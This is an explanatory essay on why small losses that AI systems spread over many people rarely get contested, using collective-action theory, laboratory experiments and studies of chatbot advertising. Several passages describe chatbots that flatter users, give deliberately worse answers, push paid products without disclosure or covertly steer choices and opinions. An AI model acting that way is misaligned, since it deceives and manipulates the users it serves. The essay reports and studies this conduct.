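# Why small, widely spread harms from AI systems go uncontested

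## Small losses spread over many people: definitions and arithmetic

A diffuse harm is a loss that is small for each person but large in total because many people bear it. Unauthorised charges on phone bills are an old example. AI systems can cause such losses too, as when a pricing model adds a little to some customers' grocery bills or a support chatbot wastes twenty minutes of each user's time. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use, often keeps the whole gain. The affected public, meaning everyone who bears losses from the system, may include people who never used it.

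Suppose a system costs each of 10 million users $30 a year. To contest the loss, a user has to find it, work out where it came from and pursue a refund. That takes two hours, which the user values at $60. Someone who does all this and wins ends up $30 worse off than someone who did nothing. So nobody acts, and $300 million a year goes unchallenged.

### Three quantities

The example uses three numbers: the loss per person (L), the number of people (N) and the cost of contesting (C), meaning the time, money and effort one person must spend to notice, trace and challenge the loss. If p is the chance of winning, a person who cares only about the money will act when p × L is greater than C. A harm is diffuse when L is below C but N × L is far above C. In the example, L is half of C, so this person would not act even if certain to win, while N × L is five million times C.

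The total loss alone is a poor guide to whether anyone will object. If the same $300 million were spread over 1,000 people, each would lose $300,000 and would probably hire a lawyer.

If all 10 million users contested separately, they would spend $600 million to recover $300 million. One challenge that ended the practice for everybody would be worth a great deal, but whoever paid for it would get back $30, and the other 9,999,999 users would benefit without paying (free riding). Staying passive because one's own expected gain is below the cost is called rational apathy.

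The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A win in the example recovers one year's loss, but if it fixed the price for good, the person would recover the $60 after two years. If software cut the two hours to twenty minutes, C would fall to $10, and one year's loss would be enough to justify acting, provided the chance of success was better than one in three. But a quicker complaint form lowers only part of C, because people still have to notice the loss before they open the form. The formula also leaves out that people complain out of anger or principle, even at a loss to themselves.

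### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) sorts the harms of AI by whose interest suffers. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to the interest of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, whose members may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is a setback to an interest held by society at large, beyond the sum of individual interests. For example, when a facial recognition system is biased, a person of colour who suffers discrimination because of it bears an individual harm, and all the people of colour it scans bear a collective harm. Everyone else, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the damage to that interest is a societal harm.

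Under this scheme, the $30 is an individual harm and the $300 million is a collective one. The example includes no societal harm, though it might if, for example, so many firms priced this way that nobody could trust a posted price. Smuha counts only wrongful setbacks as harms, and some of these losses, such as a personalised price, may be lawful, so "loss" is the safer word until someone has shown that they are wrongful.

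Smuha's main concern is societal harm, but the obstacles in the article also apply to the $30 loss. A person may judge the loss too small to justify the cost of challenging it, as in the arithmetic above (Smuha calls this the threshold problem). Opaque systems can leave people unaware of a harm, or unable to prove it and its cause (the knowledge gap problem). People may also consent to a practice in return for some benefit, which makes it harder for others to object on their behalf (the egocentrism problem).

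Laws that depend on an injured individual coming forward face all of these problems. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that the European Union's digital rules are good at catching an identifiable injury or an illegal act but poor at catching the combined effect of many design decisions that are each lawful. The board acknowledges that measurements of the resulting effects on trade are still scarce.

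McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, distinguish cases where "scale is more" from cases where "scale is different". The $300 million is the first kind, the sum of ten million instances of one effect. Manipulative interface designs can look trivial in the same way when one considers a single user. In the second kind, new kinds of effect appear once an activity is common enough. An arbitrary hiring rule at one firm costs an applicant one job, and the applicant tries the next firm. If every firm uses software with the same rule, the applicant is shut out of the whole trade, an argument McKenna and Hartzog take from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Refunding $30 to each user would repair the harm in the worked example, but compensating rejected applicants one at a time would leave them shut out of the trade.

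McKenna and Hartzog do not think that scale always calls for more law. Once a practice becomes the norm, people and firms have a reason to adapt to it, and the harm may shrink on its own. This is a fair objection to worrying about every small loss, but people can adapt only to something they know about.

### From a loss to a demand that someone hears

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, gave sociologists of law terms for the steps between a loss and a complaint. Naming happens when people recognise that an experience has injured them. Blaming happens when they hold someone else at fault and believe that something could be done about it. Claiming happens when they seek a remedy from whoever they hold responsible. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side refuses or stalls.

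Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. A worker names the injury when he comes to see his breathlessness as a problem, blames when he holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks for compensation.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, most losses drop out early, before they become disputes, because people do not perceive the injury, do not connect it with anyone, or complain to friends but never approach the party at fault. This is hard to check, because asking people whether something has injured them may change what they perceive. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that these stages blur into one another and that a survey of grievances cannot record injuries that nobody perceived.

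One way round the difficulty is to start from documents. Felstiner and colleagues suggest reading loan contracts to find the victims of unfair loans, and phone bills can be used in a similar way. "Cramming" means adding unauthorised charges to a phone bill. The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, sued one operation that had taken more than $37 million this way over five years. An expert in the case surveyed 1,087 of the supposed customers. Nearly 97% had not agreed to buy anything, and only 5% knew they were paying.

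The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, described crammed charges as low as $1.99 a month, or about $24 a year, which is close to the $30 in the worked example. It estimated that 15 to 20 million American households had such charges each year, but this figure is rough because it drew partly on the same survey of one operation's victims. The 5% figure is better founded, though it also comes from a single operation, one flagrant enough to end up in court. The FCC took it to mean that the complaints it received greatly understated the problem. If the worked example followed the same pattern, 500,000 users would know about their $30 loss, and the other 9.5 million would not, so they would never compare it with the $60.

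Tracing a loss can be harder with AI than with a phone bill. Smuha describes a problem of "many hands" at several levels: components from different developers interact in one system, different people in the deploying organisation shape how it runs, and networks of organisations use it together. A shopper who has overpaid might blame the shop, the delivery app or the firm that sold the pricing software, and each could blame another.

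Naming, blaming and claiming are not enough. A forum, such as a complaints desk, regulator or court, must also hear the demand and be able to act on it. The law often lets people invoke only their own rights. Smuha contrasts this with EU environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge some official decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. A forum may also be unable to enforce its decisions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not complied with European privacy fines and has no establishment or assets in the EU.

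So a loss can escape correction at four points:

1. The people who bear it do not notice it.
2. They notice it but cannot trace it to anyone.
3. They trace it but make no demand, because the demand costs more than it would bring.
4. They make a demand and no forum with any power hears it.

Making one stage of a dispute easier does little for people who are stuck at another. Cheaper courts, for example, don't help someone who has not noticed the loss. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms to widen access to justice could even deepen inequality, because the people best placed to use them have already got through the earlier stages.

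### Leaving, evading, rating and contesting

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit usually takes less effort, and it can work very well when enough customers leave at once.

A user who leaves quietly gives no reason. If 3% of the 10 million users quit every month for other reasons, the deployer would struggle to pick out another 5,000 who left over a hidden $30 loss from those 300,000 departures. It may also have little reason to look. Suppose the deployer earned $120 a year from each user before the change and earns $150 after it. Eight million users at $150 bring in as much as ten million at $120, so the deployer loses revenue only if more than a fifth of users leave. If only 5% of users know about the loss, at most 5% can leave because of it.

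Hirschman also saw that the customers who care most about quality, and whose complaints would have been the most useful, are often the first to leave. Some affected people, such as job applicants whom a screening tool rejects, cannot leave because they were never the deployer's customers.

Contestation is a kind of voice in which people explicitly demand an explanation, a remedy or a change from those responsible. Pi and colleagues use roughly this definition, and they distinguish contestation from what they call algorithmic resistance, meaning tactics for getting around a system. A shopper who opens a private browser window in the hope of a lower price is evading the pricing system. The shopper may save the $30 but demands nothing of the deployer, and everyone else keeps paying. Contestation also differs from ordinary feedback, since a user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down may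 help the deployer improve the product but is not asking anyone to justify a decision or put it right.

Pi and colleagues analysed 43 cases of contestation over AI. Where the harm was tangible and fell on identifiable people, those people usually began the challenge themselves. For example, British students, each with a lot at stake, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that set their A-level grades. Where the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute, public-interest groups could act on behalf of the people exposed to it. This pattern fits the arithmetic but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers looked for well-documented cases in which somebody had made a demand, and so had no uncontested harms for comparison.

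### What AI adds

The AI behaviour in question comes in several forms:

- A pricing system charges people different amounts for the same thing, as in the price tests that the grocery-delivery company Instacart ran.
- An assistant recommends a product because someone paid for the recommendation, and does not disclose it.
- An automated system refuses a refund, an insurance claim or a benefit to which the person had a right.
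- A chatbot flatters its user when it should correct them, or gives worse answers than it could because those are cheaper to produce.
- A customer-service bot keeps people going round in circles, which costs them time and saves the deployer staff.

Wrongful denials fit the definition least well, because a refused operation is not a small loss. That makes them a useful comparison, because if people rarely contest even those, they are unlikely to contest the $30 loss.

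Firms did most of these things before they had AI. One difference is that a single update to a model can change how a company treats millions of people overnight, at almost no cost per person. A shop once had to retrain its sales staff to change how it treated customers.

Kommerskollegium notes that firms can now tailor prices and offers to an individual's behaviour in ways that used to be much more difficult. In principle, a deployer could keep each person's loss just below the level at which that person would object, whereas the crammers had to guess at one amount that most households would not notice.

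Losses are also harder to see when they vary from person to person, because people have nothing to compare their own with. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues compare a printed newspaper with its online edition. Readers of the printed paper all see the same advertisements and know that they do, while online readers each see their own and don't know what the others are seeing. The paper calls this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation. Giving each person more information about their own case does not solve this, because a person cannot recognise a differential price by looking at one price. A careful reader could find a crammed charge on a bill, but the receipt for a personalised price is accurate, so checking it reveals no error.

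Fragmentation also stops people from complaining on behalf of others. Milano and colleagues point out that complaints about advertising have tended to come from third parties, such as a financial adviser who reports a fraudulent tax scheme or a teacher who reports an advertisement that preys on teenagers' insecurities. These people are unlikely to be fooled themselves, and when advertising is targeted they may never see the advertisement. Milano and colleagues base this argument on how the system works and do not measure how many complaints have been lost.

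Milano and Prunkl's *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* retells the story of Carmita Wood, who suffered what people now call sexual harassment before there was a term for it. Wood could make sense of the experience only after talking to Lin Farley at Cornell University, who had been discussing unwanted advances with students in a seminar. Comparing their experiences led the group to coin the term. People profiled by an algorithm go through their experiences separately and often have no such group with which to compare them. Milano and Prunkl grant, however, that the internet has made it easier than ever for people with something in common to find each other. Some comparisons are also easy to make in person, as when two friends open the same shopping app side by side to compare prices.

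Chatbot advice is hard to compare because the same question can produce a different answer each time. Two users with unequal answers cannot tell whether the deployer treated one of them worse or the wording varied by chance. Finding out requires repeating the question many times under controlled conditions. Researchers have had to test advertising the same way. Milano and Prunkl cite a 2015 experiment by Amit Datta and colleagues, who found that setting the gender in Google's ad settings to female led to fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. A woman looking at her own screen could not have known which advertisements were missing.

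## Collective action theory and its laboratory tests

Suppose all 10 million users in the $30 example knew about the overcharge and who was behind it. They would all want the same thing. But the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the members of a large group can be rational, agree completely on what they want, and still do nothing to get it.

### Olson's argument

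The argument is about collective goods (also called public goods), which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has them. A tariff is a collective good for the industry it protects, because firms that never lobbied for it also get the higher price. If one complaint made the deployer drop the overcharge for everybody, the lower price would be a collective good for the users.

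Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that one member receives, and C the cost of obtaining the good. A self-interested member will pay for the good alone if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. In the example, V is $300 million a year. If a single $60 complaint would end the overcharge, C/V is one in 5 million, so the group would gain far more than the complaint costs. But F is one in 10 million, which is half of C/V, so nobody complains.

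This is rational apathy, because complaining would not be worthwhile even if the user were the deployer's only customer. If the loss rose to $90 a year, complaining would be worthwhile, but each user would still do better if someone else did it. Free riding can therefore keep people quiet about losses that are well worth contesting.

Apathy can also set in before anyone knows there is a loss. Someone who values an hour at $30 and spends five minutes a month checking a phone bill for crammed charges uses $30 worth of time a year. A charge of $1.99 a month would take only about $24 a year, and most people who check will find nothing. Olson describes the same apathy in large meetings, where the typical participant doesn't study the issues closely because one person's effort will hardly change the decision.

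Small groups often pass the test. If the deployer had three customers and each lost $100 million, any of them would pay for the complaint. Unequal groups can pass it too. Suppose one of the 10 million users is a company that orders in bulk and loses $3,000 a year. The company will complain, and everyone else will get the lower price at no cost, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. But the company will not spend $5,000 on a lawyer to save $3,000, however much the other users would gain. The deployer could also offer the company a private discount, which would not help the other users.

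Groups of intermediate size are small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, and Olson thought they might or might not organise. In a larger group, which he called latent, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so nobody reacts. Large groups are also harder to organise, because someone has to find more members and get them to agree. Olson credits David Hume with seeing part of this in the eighteenth century. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand people could hardly manage it, because each would try to leave the work to the others.

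According to Olson, a latent group acts only if its members face selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and states collect taxes. Other large organisations sell their members something useful and lobby on the side. In the $30 example, paying $40 to whoever brought the successful complaint would be enough, because that person would get $70 for $60 worth of effort.

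Olson answers two objections. The first is that people will contribute because they know that nobody else will if they don't. This might work among five people, but in a large organisation one missing subscription makes no noticeable difference, so it gives nobody else a reason to stop paying. The second is that people act out of loyalty or conviction. Olson answers that patriotism is among the strongest loyalties, yet no major state in modern history has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions. This is good evidence that loyalty won't pay for an army every year, but weaker evidence that it won't lead one person to send a single complaint.

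Olson admitted in a footnote that a very large group could get a collective good if it cost so little that one member would gain from buying it alone. He considered this case unimportant in practice because he assumed that what large groups want usually costs far more than one member's share of the benefit. The exception matters more for software than it did for tariffs, since one update can end a loss for every user and one complaint may be enough to prompt it.

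In the second footnote, Olson says that people ignore costs and benefits below a certain threshold. He uses this to explain why people who would never give a political party money or time will still vote for it on a sunny day, although one vote almost never decides anything. The effort of a one-tap complaint might also fall below the threshold, but so might a loss of $1.99.

Olson ends with groups that "suffer in silence", including consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers. Their silence fits the theory but is poor evidence for it on its own, since a contented group would also be silent.

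### When one volunteer is enough

Olson mostly had in mind goods that need many contributors, but a complaint may need only one. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled that situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N people decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person volunteers, everybody receives a benefit b. Each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

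The game has N stable outcomes in which exactly one person volunteers and the rest do nothing. Strangers have no way of agreeing who that person should be, so theorists usually look at the outcome in which everyone volunteers with the same probability, q. For people to be willing to leave the choice to chance, both options must be worth the same to them. Volunteering is worth b − c for certain. Not volunteering is worth b multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 people steps forward:

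b − c = b × [1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − q)^(N−1) = c/b, so the chance that any one person stays passive is (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). All N people stay passive with probability

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

When the cost is half the benefit, the formula gives these results:

| People (N) | Chance that a given person volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
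| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 0.74 | 46.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.69 | 49.97% |

Each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the group is also less likely to get the benefit, although more people could provide it. As N grows, the chance that nobody volunteers rises toward c/b. People are on average no better off than if they had all volunteered, because the equation sets the expected value of either choice at b − c. For 1,000 people, with a benefit of $2 each and a cost of $1 to volunteer, the expected total is $1,000, compared with $1,999 if exactly one person volunteered.

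The $30 example falls outside this game because c is larger than b. Each user does better by staying passive whatever the others do, so nobody volunteers at any N, including N = 1. If software cut the cost to $10, c/b would be one third and the model would apply. The chance that none of the 10 million users complained would then be about one in three.

### Where a deployer would stop

This example shows how far a deployer could go if the theory were right. Suppose its pricing software raises an overcharge a dollar at a time and keeps each increase that brings in more money. All 10 million users notice it, and any of them can challenge it for $60. A challenge always succeeds, and the deployer must then refund everyone.

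Nobody contests an overcharge of $30 or $59, so the deployer takes $300 million a year at $30 and $590 million at $59. Above $60, someone might contest it. The chance that nobody does is close to 60 divided by the overcharge, so at $80 it is 75%, and the deployer can expect 75% of $800 million, or $600 million. At $120 it can expect half of $1.2 billion, which is also $600 million. Every overcharge above $60 brings in about the same expected amount because the extra revenue and the extra risk cancel out. A fine, a legal bill or bad publicity would make the higher overcharges worse than $59, so the deployer settles just below the cost of contesting. The software needs no information about that cost, and nobody at the company has to intend the result.

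In this model, a deployer can gain up to $150 million a year by adding half an hour of forms to its complaints process. The extra time costs each user $15, which raises the ceiling on uncontested harm per user by the same amount.

Real users face different costs of complaining. If one successful complaint ends the practice for everyone, the lowest of these costs limits the overcharge, and among 10 million users it may be close to zero. If a successful complaint brings a refund only to the person who made it, the deployer can overcharge by much more. Suppose users' costs are spread evenly between $20 and $100. An overcharge just under $20 would bring in almost $200 million with no complaints. At $50, 3.75 million users would complain and get their money back, but the deployer would still earn more by continuing the practice, because it would keep $312.5 million from the rest.

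### Experiments with large groups

Economists have tested Olson's argument with games in which players choose between keeping money and sharing it. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 such experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, a player had 50 tokens, each worth one cent if kept. In the main comparisons, a token put into a group account paid every member of the group, including the giver, either 0.3 or 0.75 cents. In a group of 100 at the lower rate, a shared token produced 30 cents in total, but the giver gave up one cent and got back 0.3. A player who cared only about personal earnings would give nothing.

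At the 0.3-cent rate, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, group size made no clear difference. Groups of 100 still contributed 30 to 40% of their tokens in the later rounds. Most players earned extra course credit and made their decisions over several days, which might have made them careless, but three groups of 40 who played for cash in a single session gave even more.

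In the groups of 100, between 35 and 45% of players did not log in during the later rounds, and the software counted each absence as a contribution of zero. Much of the free riding was therefore absence, and the players who logged in contributed roughly half their tokens or more.

These results count against the view that numbers alone make people selfish, but they are consistent with much of Olson's argument. Olson expected large groups to fail because each member's share shrinks, whereas Isaac and colleagues kept each person's return on a token the same as the group grew. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when the return fell as groups grew from 4 to 10.

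Members of the large groups also had more to gain from cooperating. With a return of 0.3, if everyone contributed everything, each member would earn an extra 10 cents a round in a group of four and an extra $14.50 in a group of 100. A diffuse harm is different because each user stands to get back $30 whether there are 10,000 users or 10 million.

In *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues made the individual return much smaller. They linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash, and recruited 5,160 participants. In their hardest version, a group of 100 played with an individual return of 2 cents on each euro given.

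People in groups of 60 and 100 still contributed when the return was 2 or 4 cents. Their average contributions started at between 26 and 39% of what they had and fell to between 3 and 8% by the tenth round. Over all ten rounds, groups of 100 with a 4-cent return gave 22.8%, which was not significantly different from the 26.9% given by groups of eight with a 25-cent return. Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson's prediction about large groups is wrong. However, the return had a clear effect on how much people gave, since cutting it from 4 cents to 2 reduced contributions in groups of 100 from 22.8% to 13.4%.

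How reassuring this is depends on the cost of ending the loss. If a $60 complaint would end it, the complainer gets back $30, or 50 cents on the dollar, which is within the range where players gave generously. If ending it takes a $3 million lawsuit, each dollar given to the legal fund is worth $100 to the users as a group but returns only a thousandth of a cent to the giver. That is 1/2,000 of the smallest return Weimann and colleagues tested, so the experiments cannot show what people would do in this case. However, the fund would be full if 1% of the users gave $30 each.

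The fall in contributions from round to round also matters for a lawsuit, which can need money for years. Weimann and colleagues think their results fit an existing explanation that many people give as long as others do and cut back when they find others giving less.

### Experiments with volunteers

A volunteer's dilemma is closer to a complaint than these games are, because the benefit to each person stays the same however many people share it. Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, had 203 people play it with between 1 and 100 co-players. People in larger groups were less willing to volunteer, as Diekmann's model predicts, but the decline was uneven and more people volunteered than it predicts.

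In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of 2 to 12 people play the game 20 times. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, whereas the theory predicts they would be more likely to. They explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. If everyone has even a small chance of volunteering for reasons the original model leaves out, a large group will probably contain someone who does.

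Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, took the game to larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people made one decision each, for a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. The results at the lower cost were as follows:

| Group size | Predicted to volunteer | Volunteered | Groups predicted to have a volunteer | Groups that had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
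| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | all 6 |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | the only one |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | the only one |

The theory predicted the results well for groups of three and badly for all larger groups. At the higher cost, only 41% of the groups of three had a volunteer, but every larger group again had one. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so their success rates are weak evidence by themselves. The individual choices are stronger evidence. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 when one payment would have been enough.

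In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) tested whether team size affects volunteering for real work. They hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. Afterwards they asked each worker to rate another 30 comments, which took most people about 8 to 17 minutes. If at least one person in the team agreed, every member would receive €0.90. Between 51 and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

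About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team, so they had not simply overlooked it. Most also did not enjoy the work enough to do it unpaid. When the reward depended only on the worker's own choice, 68% accepted the second round for €0.90 and 27% did so for nothing. People who thought that somebody else would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, although a selfish player would be less likely to. If that carries over to complaints, telling users that others have already complained might encourage them to complain too.

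In a follow-up, Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus, and this time team size did affect volunteering. People may feel a duty to do useful work but weigh the effort against the reward when the work seems pointless. It is hard to guess whether a user would see pursuing a $30 refund as standing up for 10 million people or would weigh the money against an afternoon on hold.

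Evidence on how group size affects cooperation is mixed. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) notes that laboratory studies have found positive, negative and null effects, while field studies suggest a curved relationship. But in the volunteer experiments, large groups consistently produced volunteers much more often than Diekmann's formula predicts.

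These experiments do not show that somebody will always contest an AI system's small overcharges. The experimenters told every participant what was at stake, put the choice in front of them and guaranteed that volunteering would work. In the phone-bill case, only 5% of the people paying the charge knew about it. The experiments also had no opponent who could make volunteering harder, for example by requiring more forms when too many people volunteered.

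### Critical mass, local rules and principle

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver developed another objection to Olson in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). A group needs only a critical mass of its members to act, meaning enough people with enough interest and resources to provide the good by themselves. A larger group is more likely to contain those people, and if the good costs the same however many people enjoy it, the larger group does not need any more of them.

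A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose one person in a million will fight a $30 overcharge to the end, however much time and money it takes. A service with 10,000 users has a 99% chance of having no such person. A service with 10 million users would have about ten on average, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. But if only 5% of its users notice the overcharge, the expected number falls to one half, and there is a 61% chance that nobody fights it. A service with enough users to supply a critical mass against visible losses may therefore lack one when the losses are hidden.

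A critical mass works best when a successful challenge changes the outcome for everyone affected. If ten determined people each get a private refund, the deployer pays $300 in total and the other users get nothing. If winning costs $3 million, ten people are unlikely to be enough unless one of them is rich or can persuade others to contribute.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged Olson's pessimism on different grounds. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations without privatising them or handing them to the state. In Törbel, Switzerland, villagers could send only as many cows to the alpine pasture as they could feed over the winter. Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tended to set clear rules about who could use the resource, give users a say in changing the rules, rely on monitoring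 by the users or by people answerable to them, and impose penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

These communities overcame Olson's problem by creating their own selective incentives. But the groups Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource for their living. Villagers can also usually see when a neighbour grazes too many cows. The users of a shopping app mostly don't know each other, have little at stake and see only their own prices. Drivers who earn their living through one ride-hailing platform and talk to each other every day are much more like Ostrom's villagers, so her findings give more reason for optimism about them.

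People also have motives other than gain. Isaac and colleagues discuss whether people may get a "warm glow" from contributing, and the 27% of workers who rated extra comments without pay show that many people will do a short, useful task when asked. Olson did not deny that such motives exist, but he thought they rarely mattered in practice for large economic groups. The experiments make that view hard to maintain for tasks that need a few minutes from a few people. They are much weaker evidence against it for campaigns that need years of work or millions of dollars.

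### Is silence efficient?

If contesting a $30 loss takes two hours worth $60, perhaps nobody should contest it. A refund only moves $30 from the deployer to the user, so the two sides together end up $60 poorer, or more if the deployer has to pay someone to handle the complaint. On this view, rational apathy is sensible for society as well as for the individual, and making complaints easier could encourage people to waste their time.

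If a chatbot makes a one-off mistake, such as misquoting a single customer's delivery fee by $30, spending two hours disputing it is not worth the customer's time.

The objection is much weaker when the loss comes from a policy. It compares the cost of a challenge with one person's loss, but a challenge that changes the policy affects everyone. A complaint that costs $60 could end a loss of $300 million a year. Steven Shavell made the general point in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System* (1982). People deciding whether to sue consider what they will win and pay but ignore the effect on how others behave in future, so they can sue too little as well as too much.

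One could still defend silence by arguing that the $300 million is only a transfer from users to the deployer, so ending the overcharge would perhaps make society fairer but no richer. This is partly right, but overcharges also do real harm because they reward companies for putting effort into hidden charges and put honest competitors at a disadvantage.

Many losses from AI systems are larger than the deployer's gain, so they are not just transfers from users to the deployer. Suppose a support chatbot wastes twenty minutes of each user's time, worth $10 at the rate in the example, and saves the deployer $2 in staff costs. Over 10 million users, people lose $100 million and the deployer saves $20 million, a net loss of $80 million. A single complaint that cost $60 and got the chatbot fixed would be well worth making, even for someone who cared only about the total across users and the deployer.

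Efficiency limits how many people should complain. If the 10 million users contested the $30 overcharge at the 21% rate in Kopányi-Peuker's largest low-cost group, they would spend time worth $126 million on something that one successful complaint could have settled. But no user has any particular reason to be the one who complains.

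## Experiments on whether users notice what an AI system costs them

People who use a chatbot or a shopping assistant, unlike the players in the laboratory games, have to find out for themselves what is at stake. Experiments can measure how often they do, because researchers know exactly what the system did to each user and can count how many noticed.

### Advertising inside the answer

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a lookalike of ChatGPT that worked advertisements into its answers. The system inferred a user's interests from the conversation, picked a related product from a list and had the model mention it. 179 people used the chatbot for a few short tasks, such as writing a story or planning meals, believing the study was about chatbot personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw ones labelled "Sponsored".

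In the groups with advertisements, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. Some mistook the brand names for sources. Yet the version with advertisements scored much lower on a benchmark of general answer quality.

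The ratings are rough because each of the six groups had only about 30 people. The chatbot also mentioned products about eight times per conversation, probably more than a company would risk in a commercial product, so real users might find the advertising harder to spot. Some participants who got tired of a product told the chatbot to stop mentioning it. This might improve the next answer, but they were not demanding anything of the company.

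A product mention does the user little harm unless it changes what they buy, so Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people chose in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In the study, 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

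| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

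A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Most participants scored zero, since only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who talked to the covert one reported any bias. Those who did notice bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

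The chatbots praised sponsored books, but the techniques most closely associated with success played down the alternatives, either by attaching caveats to them or by describing them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques. A dull description of another book gives shoppers much less reason for suspicion than a gushing description of the sponsored one.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a choice between the book and $1, and between 30 and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. They conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But most people preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so the result may mostly reflect how little they wanted any book. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage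 points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept one. The experiment also covered only one cheap product and one session, and nobody spent their own money. Paying $100 more for a sponsored laptop than for an equally good one would be a clearer loss, and perhaps easier to notice.

On a service with 10 million users, 14.6% is still 1.46 million people. In the earlier example, where one person in a million will fight a loss to the end, the chance that nobody fights falls from 61% to 23% if the share of users who notice rises from 5% to 14.6%. This estimate is too optimistic, because the researchers asked participants directly whether the system had steered them, and few shops do that. The participants who noticed also only suspected, correctly, that they had been steered, and they could not confirm it from a single conversation.

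### Opinions that shift while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The side the assistant argued affected what people wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and shifted the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

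In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes toward the AI's position on issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

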